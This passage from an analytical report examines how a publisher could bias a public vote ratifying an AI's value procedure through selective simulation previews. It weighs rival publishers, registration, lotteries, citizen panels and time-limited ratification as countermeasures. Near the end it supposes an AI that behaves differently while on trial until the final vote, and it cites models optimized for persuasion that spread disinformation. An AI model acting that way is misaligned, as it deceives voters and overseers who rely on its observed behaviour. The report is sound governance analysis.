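A publisher might also try to change what the procedure concludes. Baum sorted the ways to manipulate an AI that follows society's combined values into those that affect standing (whose values count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those values are) and aggregation (how it combines them). Designers could count only their allies, ask people loaded questions or combine the answers in a way that resembles gerrymandering. Outsiders could change the values themselves by spreading propaganda, forcing people to assimilate or killing those who disagree.

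Unlike selecting previews, which changes only what voters believe about the output, altering these inputs changes the output itself. Even a complete and accurate set of previews would then show the result the manipulator wanted. The manipulation may also have happened long ago. Baum points out that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, humanity's combined values would probably give more weight to nonhumans and future generations. Publishing every run would not correct that.

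Not all influence on people's values is bad. Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good, and says that designers need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They can't derive that standard from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are. A preview that converts voters with a sound argument could count as education, even if its publisher released it only to win the vote.

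A publisher's preview campaign could change both the vote and the values that the AI later serves, because the people who read the previews are also the people whose values the procedure starts from. If an unrepresentative run won many people over to its conclusions, later runs that started from their new values might reach those conclusions more often, which would make the misleading preview more accurate. How far this could go depends on the procedure. CEV is supposed to count only the desires that people would want it to count, so it might discard whatever they had picked up from a campaign they later resented. But if idealization depends heavily on where it starts, the effect could last.

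## Would rival publishers correct one another?

A misleading preview that wins a vote hurts somebody, and anyone who expects to be hurt has a reason to publish what it left out. If opponents can run the simulator too, they may show voters what is missing, so voters won't have to work it out themselves.

### How opposed interests can force the truth out

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that, contrary to conventional wisdom, competition between interested parties does not always bring out all the relevant evidence. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need competition, since the unraveling argument works with a single sender. Competition may not be enough to protect a naive decision-maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can remove the need for sophistication.

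Suppose the publisher who shows the best three of 20 runs faces an opponent who has the same 20 and can prove what they contain. A bad procedure would typically produce six attractive runs and 14 unattractive ones. The publisher would show the six and the opponent would show the 14, so a naive voter would see the whole record and become almost certain that the procedure is bad. A good procedure would typically produce 16 attractive runs and four unattractive ones, and the same voter would become almost certain that it is good.

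Suppose the evidence published so far would lead voters to the wrong choice. The general argument is that one side prefers the right choice and can prove the facts that support it, so that side will publish them.

Limited space can prevent rival publishers from correcting one another. If each side may show only three previews, voters will usually see three attractive runs and three unattractive ones, whether the procedure is good or bad. By this report's own calculation from the earlier probabilities, those six previews lower a naive voter's probability that the procedure is good from 0.3 to 0.16, so the voter rejects good and bad procedures alike. The supporter of a good procedure could avoid this by publishing a count, such as "16 of the 20 runs looked attractive", which fits in one sentence and can't be refuted by the opponent.

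Rivalry also helps rational voters. In the seven-topic example, a publisher wins approval 60% of the time by previewing a single topic. An opponent with the same simulator would preview the other six and expose every bad procedure, which cuts the chance of approval to 30%. The opponent can't lower it further, because the supporter can preview all seven topics too. In the vote on wilderness, religion and space, an opponent would defeat the procedure by revealing which cause it favours.

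### When competition reveals less

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) asked when competition reliably informs people, whatever the senders want. They began with an example of two drug companies in which competition fails to do so. The example works equally well with two developers whose procedures are on the same ballot, along with the fallback.

Each procedure is good with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Half of the voters always pick whichever procedure is more likely to be good. The other half do so only if that probability is above 0.5, and otherwise choose the fallback. Each developer can publish everything about its own procedure or nothing, and wants as many votes as possible. Their expected vote shares are:

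| | B publishes nothing | B publishes everything |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A publishes everything | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

A developer that publishes will probably reveal that its procedure is bad, and then the voters who always pick a procedure go to its rival. Each developer therefore gets more votes by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. Both stay silent and get 25% each. If they had agreed to publish, they would have had 34% each, and voters would have been better informed than they were under competition. If each developer could preview the other's procedure, it would be willing to expose its rival, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

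The two cases differ in what each sender can reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others publish, can produce on its own any more informative result that the senders could produce together. They proved that a setting is Blackwell-connected if and only if collusion can never reveal more than competition, whatever the senders' preferences. The condition is sufficient because if colluding senders would reveal more, at least one of them must be better off that way, and it could have revealed the extra information alone. If all senders also have access to the same experiments, adding another sender can't make the least informative equilibrium less informative. If their interests are strictly opposed as well, they reveal as much as possible.

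These results assume that senders publish simultaneously and that everyone sees the results of their experiments. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) let senders see their results privately and decide what to prove, and still found that competition tends to increase disclosure. The effect of competition is less predictable when senders publish in turn, because a sender may keep quiet for fear of provoking a rival into revealing more. But in *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment with the same title as the theoretical paper, Wu and Ye found that two senders taking turns revealed more in total than one sender.

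*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) found that even senders who can each test only their own proposal disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. A ballot, however, would probably offer only a few procedures.

### A voter between two biased publishers

Publishers don't have to be direct opponents for competition to work. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, studied a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares the user's interests. They assume that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. In symbols, there are non-negative weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

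|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. Here *u* is the user's payoff and *U*ᵢ is provider *i*'s, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' interests. In the paper's example, drug companies sponsor medical AIs that want patients to recover but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Each AI is biased, but the biases cancel out in the average, which matches what a doctor wants.

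An invented example shows how this could work in a ratification vote. The voter cares equally about privacy and animals, while one publisher cares only about privacy and the other only about animals. The procedure will turn out in one of three equally likely ways, with these payoffs from approval, measured against the fallback:

| | Privacy publisher | Animal publisher | Voter |
|---|---|---|---|
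| Good for both | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Good for privacy only | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Good for animals only | −5 | +3 | −1 |

The voter's payoff is the average of the publishers' payoffs, so *ε* is zero. With no preview, the voter expects (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = +1/3 and approves. A privacy publisher working alone would reveal only whether the procedure protects privacy. The voter would then approve the first two outcomes and expect +2/3. The animal publisher would expect −2/3, so it has a reason to reveal what happens to animals. The voter then approves only the first outcome and expects +1, the best possible result.

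No other way of hiding the facts could last either. Whenever full disclosure would make the voter better off, it would also benefit at least one publisher, because the voter's gain is the average of the publishers' gains.

Suppose both publishers sell services built on the AI and each earns an extra 6 from a yes vote. Their payoffs of +3 become +9 and their payoffs of −5 become +1, so both want approval in every case. Because the voter approves by default, the publishers publish nothing, and the voter gets +1/3 instead of +1. Publishing everything would also be an equilibrium, since neither could undo the other's disclosure, but both prefer to publish nothing. No choice of weights helps, because any weighted average of their payoffs still favors a yes in every case.

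A third publisher that loses 6 from any yes vote would solve the problem, even if it cared nothing about privacy or animals. Half of the first publisher's payoff, half of the second's and all of the third's add up to the voter's payoff in every row. (These weights total 2, which Collina and colleagues allow for their first result.)

That result applies when a single perfectly aligned AI could show the user which action is best. The user's expected payoff in every equilibrium is then within 2*ε* of what the aligned AI would provide. For a single misaligned AI, the bound that Yachbes and Tardos proved allows at most half of the possible improvement.

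The second result covers users who can learn only roughly how good each action is. They report their beliefs honestly during the conversation, and are more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. If their information largely overlaps with the AIs', they still do nearly as well as possible, with some further loss from these errors. In the third result, the user compares the providers beforehand and then consults only the best one. The loss is again at most 2*ε*, with no extra assumptions about the information.

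Collina and colleagues also tested how easily a group of models can meet their condition. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and compared its answers with those of 100 versions given reworded instructions. The best weighted average of those versions had about 52% less error than the best single version. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. Weighted combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people's survey answers better than the best single model did.

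Those experiments show that averaging can remove differences between models, but it does not remove the bias shared by developers who all profit from a yes vote. In separate simulations of the competition, with up to six providers, the user's payoff never fell below the predicted minimum. In most cases, adding a second provider increased the payoff significantly.

Publishers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones acquitted. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as with no evidence. A ratification campaign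 would therefore need to give publishers time to answer one another's previews.

An electorate is harder to serve than one user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, studied many users with different interests. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, competition can serve everyone well. If each provider must offer everyone the same system, then in some equilibria providers reveal almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from everybody to stop some users from acting on it.

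This is a problem because making every preview public was a strong safeguard against a single publisher who coordinates private messages. Public systems still work if providers can reveal everything they know and some providers' interests are positive mixtures of the users' interests. A company that profits from every yes vote might not meet the second condition. The comparison with voting is also inexact, because these users each make their own decision, while voters are all bound by a shared one.

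### What rivals would need

Rivals can't expose a hidden run if only the official publisher has the simulator. They would need open access, meaning the simulator, its data and the procedure's full specification, or at least the right to run the simulator on someone else's computers. On a ballot with several procedures, every developer would need this access for all of them. Otherwise they might stay silent, as the two developers did.

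Rival publishers also need computing power to correct one another. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two food companies, one of which uses genetically modified ingredients and would benefit from evidence that they are safe. If that company can settle the question alone, it does. If each company can produce only a limited amount of evidence, its rival stays silent, and the public learns less than if the two had colluded. Likewise, an opponent with enough computing power for only ten noisy runs can't replace the thousands that an official publisher withholds.

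When runs are expensive, groups on the same side may each wait for another to pay for them. The paper also cites Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who showed that when evidence is costly to gather, hiring two advocates with opposed interests can be better than hiring one unbiased investigator. Giving each campaign a public budget of simulator time would apply the same idea.

Two companies with competing procedures disagree about which one voters should choose, but both may want to avoid the fallback. Each would eagerly publish the other's failures but wouldn't want to publish evidence that simulations of this kind are unreliable. Voters would need to hear that evidence from someone who gains if both procedures lose.

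Rivals may also lie. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) modelled two sources with opposite biases that can misreport the facts but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Adding the second source improves the receiver's decisions if that source's penalty for lying is high enough. If the penalty is low, the second source adds distortions of its own, and a sufficiently sceptical receiver may do better with only one source.

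AI could make rival publishers more misleading. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. In the simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Open access to the value procedure would make it riskier for publishers to lie about a run, because anyone could repeat it with the same settings and random choices.

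### Would rivals find the equilibrium?

The guarantees above describe equilibria, and publishers might never reach one. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding a sender's best response to its rivals is NP-hard even with two senders, so no polynomial-time method can do it in general unless P = NP. Approximating the best response can be just as hard. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it.

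These are worst cases, and neither proof covers an ordinary yes-or-no vote. The first requires many possible states and actions, and the second uses four actions and a receiver who is sometimes indifferent between the best ones. Hossain and colleagues show that a fully revealing equilibrium is easy to construct when the receiver has a single best action in every state. For a yes-or-no decision with two publishers, each publisher needs only two possible messages.

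To be useful, an opponent only has to find an unpublished run that would lose the publisher votes. It doesn't have to solve the whole game. In the simulations by Collina and colleagues, providers reached an equilibrium just by taking turns making profitable changes.

A greater worry is that such step-by-step improvement might stop short of full revelation. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for local equilibria, where no sender can gain from a small change. The ones they found were typically better for the senders than full revelation. Direct opponents could not both prefer such a result, because what one gains the other loses, but publishers with partly shared interests could. They might reach it by tuning their campaigns separately, without agreeing to hide anything.

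### Too many previews to read

A publisher who can't hide a bad result might bury it among many other previews. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, but real voters have limited time. Someone who reads five of 1,000 published previews at random has a 0.5% chance of seeing the one with the bad result. Opponents could add to the confusion by publishing conflicting previews, and voters might disregard them all.

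One reply is that voters can choose one publisher to rely on instead of reading everything. The third result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* covers this case. Providers who want to influence the user must first be chosen, so they have to offer something more useful than their rivals. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. If senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, a receiver who deals with only one of them gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium. According to Collina and colleagues, this result depends on some chance that any given sender fully shares the receiver's interests.

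Relying on the most informative publisher would take voters less time but more judgment, because they would first have to know which publisher that is. In a one-off vote, no publisher would have a track record, and many people would probably choose one they already agreed with.

Naive voters can't rely on better-informed people to protect them either. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) studied firms selling to customers who fail to treat silence as bad news. They found that competition and sophisticated customers didn't necessarily protect these naive customers, and that educating consumers could even encourage exploitation. But those firms were competing for sales, and an opponent who wants a no vote has a stronger reason to tell naive voters what a preview leaves out.

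Voters could leave the reading to newspapers, parties or AI assistants. An assistant could read all 1,000 previews and report how many looked bad, but its developer might also profit from a yes vote.

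## Which rules on the publisher would limit its power?

Rules about which simulations the publisher runs and which results it shows would limit selection directly, though most of them stop one kind of selection and still allow another. A high voting threshold can make selective previews less effective, and rival publishers can supply what is missing, but neither stops the publisher from selecting.

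### Registering every run

The publisher would have to register each run publicly before starting it, as drug companies do with trials, and list the settings and the questions the preview will answer. It would then have to publish every result before voting began. The publisher could no longer present the best three of twenty runs as the only three, because the register would list the other seventeen.

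Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, give some idea of how much advance registration could matter. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a benefit. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

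Unpublished trials probably explain little of this drop, since 88% of the large trials in the analysis were published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier investigators often chose which result to feature after seeing them all. A heart trial may measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and investigators who register a trial must name the main one beforehand. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half might have looked successful if the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterward.

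A register of runs also needs to list the questions, because otherwise a publisher could choose among a single run's conclusions just as it could choose among runs without a register.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. All the unregistered trials were older than the registered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The later trials don't seem to have faced tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 12 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so those investigators can only have registered after work had begun. A publisher with the same freedom could look at some results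 before registering the questions that came out well.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. According to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. *Preregistration in practice* found that psychology studies with a registered plan had larger samples but reported no fewer positive results and no smaller effects.

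A stricter scheme, the registered report, has a better record. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that these papers tend to have fewer positive findings. It also describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and judged the registered reports much more rigorous. This may be because someone other than the researcher has to approve the plan, though careful researchers may also be more likely to choose the scheme.

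Registration alone doesn't require a good plan. In the seven-topic example, the publisher could register one run on one topic chosen at random, publish the full result and still win approval 60% of the time. Similarly, the cancer comparison found that certain features of a trial's design were associated with its results whether or not the trial was registered.

Someone also has to catch the runs that a publisher doesn't register. Dai and colleagues mention the drug company GSK, which concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Legal filings revealed this, but voters can't wait for a lawsuit. The simulator would have to run only on computers that an outside auditor monitors, with the auditor publishing the log before the vote.

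### Letting someone else choose the questions

An independent body could choose the topics, the settings and the form of the published summary. In the seven-topic example, a body whose only aim was to help voters decide well would preview four topics, which is enough to expose every bad procedure. It would be hard to create a body with only that aim.

Oregon has given part of a similar job to ordinary voters. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, organizers recruit about two dozen people who roughly represent the state's electorate. The panel spends four or five days questioning supporters and opponents of a ballot measure, then writes a page of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the official voters' pamphlet. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes some safeguards. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. The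 commission overseeing the reviews can't take money from for-profit companies, unions or political action committees, and six of its eleven members are former panelists.

Gastil and Knobloch (2021), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, studied the first two official panels, which met in 2010. One of them considered Measure 73, which raised minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers, and voted 21 to 3 against it. The researchers then ran an online experiment with 431 people who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet. One group saw the panel's page, another saw the official summary and cost estimate, a third saw an introductory letter, and a fourth saw nothing. Among people who had decided how to vote, 40% of those who saw the panel's page supported the measure, compared with 66% to 69% in the other groups.

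That is a large effect for one page, but it doesn't prove that readers made better decisions. Gastil (2017) points out in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* that nobody has standing to say which vote was right, and that if such a judge existed, there would be little point in building democratic institutions.

It is easier to show that readers learned something. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) reports surveys on five ballot measures in 2014. People who had read a panel's page answered 8 to 17 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly than people who had not. The average gain was larger than the gap between voters with the least and the most formal education. But in Colorado, the state's ordinary voting guide seemed to inform people about as well.

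A panel that can lower support for a measure by more than 25 points has the kind of power this rule is supposed to take from the publisher, and the panel's organizers have power over it. According to Participedia, a website about public participation, the organizers choose the panelists, the advocates and the background witnesses. In 2010 they could afford only two reviews, so they also had to choose which measures to examine. Gastil and Knobloch recommended fixed criteria for that choice, such as how unsure voters are and how much money is at stake. They also observed that opponents of a measure rarely have a campaign ready, and without one, equal time doesn't give both sides an equal chance.

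Even a fair panel can pass a weak claim on to its readers. Measure 74 would have set up a supply system for medical marijuana. After reading the panel's page on it, more people believed that existing law forced many patients onto the black market. Gastil and Knobloch thought this might be a modest exaggeration, because the measure's advocates hadn't clearly established it in front of the panel.

The layout of the page matters as well. The marijuana panel voted 13 to 11 in favour, yet people who read its page became less likely to support the measure. Gastil and colleagues point out that the page opened with a worry about enforcement. In 2014 they removed the panel's vote from two other pages, which made no significant difference to how readers planned to vote. In a county survey where they varied the order of the arguments, 63% of readers rated the opposing arguments weak when those came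 second, and 61% rated them strong when they came first. The order didn't significantly change how people voted, but the editor of a page of previews would have the same opportunity to influence readers' judgments by choosing what comes first.

Voters may not accept an independent panel as neutral either. In 2014, Gastil and colleagues showed 110 people a panel's findings on labels for genetically modified food. Only 22% thought the findings were neutral, while 49% saw a bias against the measure and 30% a bias in favour. A larger group of Oregon voters ranked what they would need to know before trusting a review, and put its funding first.

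The panels also had trouble reaching voters. Measure 73 passed with 57% of the vote despite the panel's criticism. Gastil and Knobloch estimated that 60% of voters didn't know about the panel's page and that 66% of those voters supported the measure. Only about 20% read the page thoroughly, and 35% of them supported it. If everyone had read the page that closely and reacted the same way, the measure would have failed. By 2014, 36% of Oregon voters were reading the pages. A vote on an AI's values might attract more attention, but its panel would be new to voters.

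A permanent panel also needs protection from being defunded or abolished. Oregon Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026) requires the commission to determine before each general election whether it has enough money to do its job. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature proposed to abolish the commission. For a ratification vote, lawmakers could secure the panel's budget before anyone knew what the previews would show, so that a publisher's allies could not cut its funding after unfavorable results.

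Choosing a simulator's settings is also more technical than judging a sentencing law. Citizens could decide that they want to know about punishment, family life and animals, but they would probably need experts to tell them how long the simulated people should reflect or how much randomness to allow. Those choices can reverse a result. One precaution is to make the panel fix every setting before it sees any output. Otherwise the panel could rerun the simulation with different settings until it got a result it liked, as a publisher could.

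### Drawing previews by lottery

With a public lottery, no one would choose the previews. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 runs of a procedure, and 5% of them contain an outcome that voters would reject, such as the end of private life. A publisher who picks the previews could show 59 runs, or even 950, without including a bad one. If a lottery picks them, each preview has a 95% chance of missing the bad outcome. The chance that 59 previews all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so voters have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run.

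This arithmetic is standard, though applying it to previews is new here. The number of previews needed rises quickly as the bad outcome gets rarer:

| Share of runs with the bad outcome | Random previews needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 59 random previews all look acceptable, voters can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the runs are bad. They can't rule out 1%, because if 1% of the runs were bad, all 59 previews would still look acceptable 55% of the time. Voters who would refuse a 1% chance of disaster would need several hundred previews.

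Choosing previews by lottery also makes a small number of them informative. When a publisher could pick the best three of twenty noisy runs, a bad procedure produced three attractive previews 96.5% of the time. With three runs picked at random, that happens only 2.7% of the time, so three attractive previews would deserve the confidence that a naive voter already gives them.

Few people would read 59 previews. If the reading were divided by sending each voter one random preview, about 95% of voters would see nothing wrong. It would be better to publish all 59 with a count of how many contain each outcome that voters said they were worried about. An independent panel could do the counting.

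The lottery needs an agreed population of runs to draw from, and the publisher could manipulate which runs are included. Suppose it adds 9,000 harmless runs to the original 1,000, perhaps on questions that nobody disputes. The 50 bad runs now make up 0.5% of the total, and the chance that 59 random previews include one drops from 95% to about 26%, even though each draw is still fair. To prevent this, someone other than the publisher must decide which versions of the procedure belong on the list and how many runs each version gets. The publisher must also lock the list before the draw, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of every run so that it can't swap runs later.

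Bostrom's suggestion of showing biographies of randomly selected people raises the same problem. If 5% of the people in a simulated future have terrible lives, 59 random biographies will probably include at least one of those lives. But someone has to decide whether the draw includes animals and digital minds, which is close to deciding whose lives matter.

If the simulator is wrong about how people would reflect, every run may share the mistake, in which case drawing more runs by lottery won't reveal it.

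### An office that the publisher partly controls

Someone has to keep the register and hold the lottery, and a government might create an office for this. The publisher might have some influence over the office, perhaps through appointments or the budget. Lipnowski and colleagues found that a weaker office sometimes serves voters better than a more independent one.

The numbers from their central bank example also fit a ballot on which voters can reject a procedure, adopt it for a trial period or adopt it permanently. Suppose the procedure is equally likely to be good or bad, and that these are the voters' payoffs, measured against rejection:

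| | Trial | Permanent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Good procedure | +3/4 | +1 |
| Bad procedure | −1/4 | −1 |

With no report, voters choose the trial and expect 1/4. They adopt the procedure permanently if they are at least 75% sure it is good, and reject it if they are less than 25% sure. The publisher prefers permanent adoption to the trial, and the trial to rejection. It also writes the official plan for the office's report.

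If the office always follows the plan, the publisher does best to order a report that is right three times out of four. After a favourable report, voters are exactly 75% sure and adopt the procedure permanently. After an unfavourable one, they are 25% sure and still agree to a trial. Their expected payoff is 1/4, so the report gains them nothing even though the office follows the plan.

Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the publisher secretly dictates the report. Voters know this, so the original plan can no longer persuade them to adopt the procedure permanently. To persuade them, the publisher has to order a plan that reveals the whole truth whenever the publisher doesn't dictate the report. After a favourable report, voters are again 75% sure that the procedure is good, and an unfavourable one now proves that it is bad. The voters' expected payoff rises to 1/3. Lipnowski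 and colleagues call this productive mistrust, and show that it can happen when a fully trusted sender would have revealed only part of the truth.

Weakening an office on purpose would be a mistake. If the publisher's chance of dictating the report is even slightly above one in three, the publisher does best to order an uninformative report, and voters are back to 1/4. Nobody could set an office's independence that precisely. In the earlier yes-or-no example, mistrust never improved the voter's accuracy.

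Full disclosure would give the voters in this example 1/2, more than they would get from any office that follows the publisher's plan. The office should therefore write the plan itself. Protecting its staff from interference does little for voters if the staff only carry out the publisher's plan.

### A promise to reject anything less than full disclosure

Voters could force full disclosure by promising to reject anything less, if the publisher believed them. A single voter would find that promise hard to keep, and Alonso and Câmara explain why an electorate would probably break it too. If a very informative preview made voters 90% sure that the procedure was good, most of them would rather approve it than keep their word. A minority who need to be 95% sure would want to hold the others to the promise, but they wouldn't have enough votes. A publisher who foresees this can ignore the promise.

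The minority might go to court if the promise had the force of law. They would then have to prove that the preview wasn't informative enough, which Alonso and Câmara think would typically be hard.

Lawmakers could make the promise easier to enforce by replacing "full disclosure" with conditions that a judge can check. The law might cancel the vote unless the auditor's log matches the register, every result is public and the lottery has taken place. Enforcement would then no longer depend on the majority's self-restraint on election day. A publisher would still look for gaps in these conditions, and a legislature that wanted the procedure to pass could repeal the law.

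### Voting without previews

One way to limit the publisher's power is to ban previews. Alonso and Câmara's results offer some support for a ban, because under simple majority rule, the previews that best serve the publisher leave most voters no better off, on average, than they would be with none.

A ban would rule out previews that the publisher designs for its own benefit, but it would also rule out previews from a lottery or an independent panel, which could help most voters. Suppose voters think a procedure is 70% likely to be good, and would approve it if they thought that at least 50% likely. If they see no preview, they will vote yes and be wrong 30 times in 100. A publisher that wants approval would not intend to show these voters anything, so it would welcome a ban.

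A ban also removes the chance to catch a disastrous fault before the AI acts on it. It would be hard to enforce, because anybody with access to the simulator could leak a result. Officials would also have to silence critics who had found a real fault along with campaigners who had picked a misleading scene.

One compromise is to hide the previews from voters but let a small body check them for faults on a short public list, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of free elections. The body would announce only whether the procedure passed. This resembles the limited veto that Bostrom favoured. It also leaves little room for the tactic that Alonso and Câmara describe, in which a chosen endorser tells particular groups to vote yes, because a single pass or fail result can't be targeted at particular groups. The publisher must have no part in picking the body's members. Voters would learn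 nothing about faults that aren't on the list.

### Ratifying for a limited period

All of these rules try to prevent a mistaken vote, but voters could also keep the power to correct one. They might ratify a procedure for five years, or let the AI give advice based on its conclusions before allowing it to act on them, and then vote again after seeing some of the results. A Swiss court could annul the vote on married couples' taxes because the "no" had changed nothing. If an AI has already reshaped the world after a "yes" vote, a court may be unable to reverse the changes.

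Suppose the publisher's previews again win approval for 60 of every 100 procedures, and 30 of those 60 are bad. If the vote is final, all 30 bad procedures stay in force. If a trial period exposes 80% of them and voters then withdraw those, six remain. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the trial never makes a good procedure look bad.

The benefit shrinks if voters become less careful. People who can change their minds later should demand less evidence now, so their threshold for approval might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. With a prior of 0.3, they would then approve every procedure without seeing a preview. Of every 100 procedures, 70 would be bad, and the trial would expose 56 of those and miss 14. That is still fewer than 30, but more than twice as many as before, and all 70 would have operated for five years.

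The publisher's power would be more limited if the AI's authority lapsed at the end of the period unless people renewed it, because the publisher would have to persuade them again. If the AI instead kept its authority until people voted to remove it, the publisher would only have to prevent or win that vote. An expiry date also means that no court has to undo a change that people have come to rely on.

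An expiry date may not make the decision reversible in practice. After five years, hospitals and power grids might depend on the AI, and switching it off could be so painful that voters would accept almost anything to avoid it. The same problem arises in Romer and Rosenthal's old bridge example, except that here the first vote has made the fallback worse. The AI's conclusions might also have changed what voters value by then. And five good years would be weak evidence about a procedure whose worst conclusions concern the distant future, particularly if the AI can tell that it is on trial and behaves differently until the final vote.

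The first stage should therefore exclude anything a later vote couldn't reverse, such as giving away resources permanently or altering people's values. For some procedures, that might leave very little to try out.

Several of the rules depend on one another. A lottery needs a register to fix its list of runs and an independent body to decide what belongs on it, while a register needs that body to approve the plan. The table shows which kinds of selection each rule stops:

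| Rule | Selection it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Register every run and publish all results | Hiding bad runs, and choosing the questions after seeing the answers | A slanted plan that the publisher announces openly |
| Have an independent body design the previews | Slanted questions, settings and summaries by the publisher | The body's own choices, and the influence of whoever appoints it |
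| Draw previews by public lottery | Hand-picking attractive runs | Padding the list of runs, and faults that every run shares |
| Use a partly independent office | Some of the reports that the publisher would dictate | A slanted official plan, if the publisher writes it |
| Promise to reject anything less than full disclosure | Every kind, if voters keep the promise | A majority with good reason to break it |
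| Show no previews | Every kind | Faults that a preview would have revealed |
| Ratify for a limited period | None, but voters can correct some of the resulting mistakes | Harm during the trial, and anything that can't be undone |
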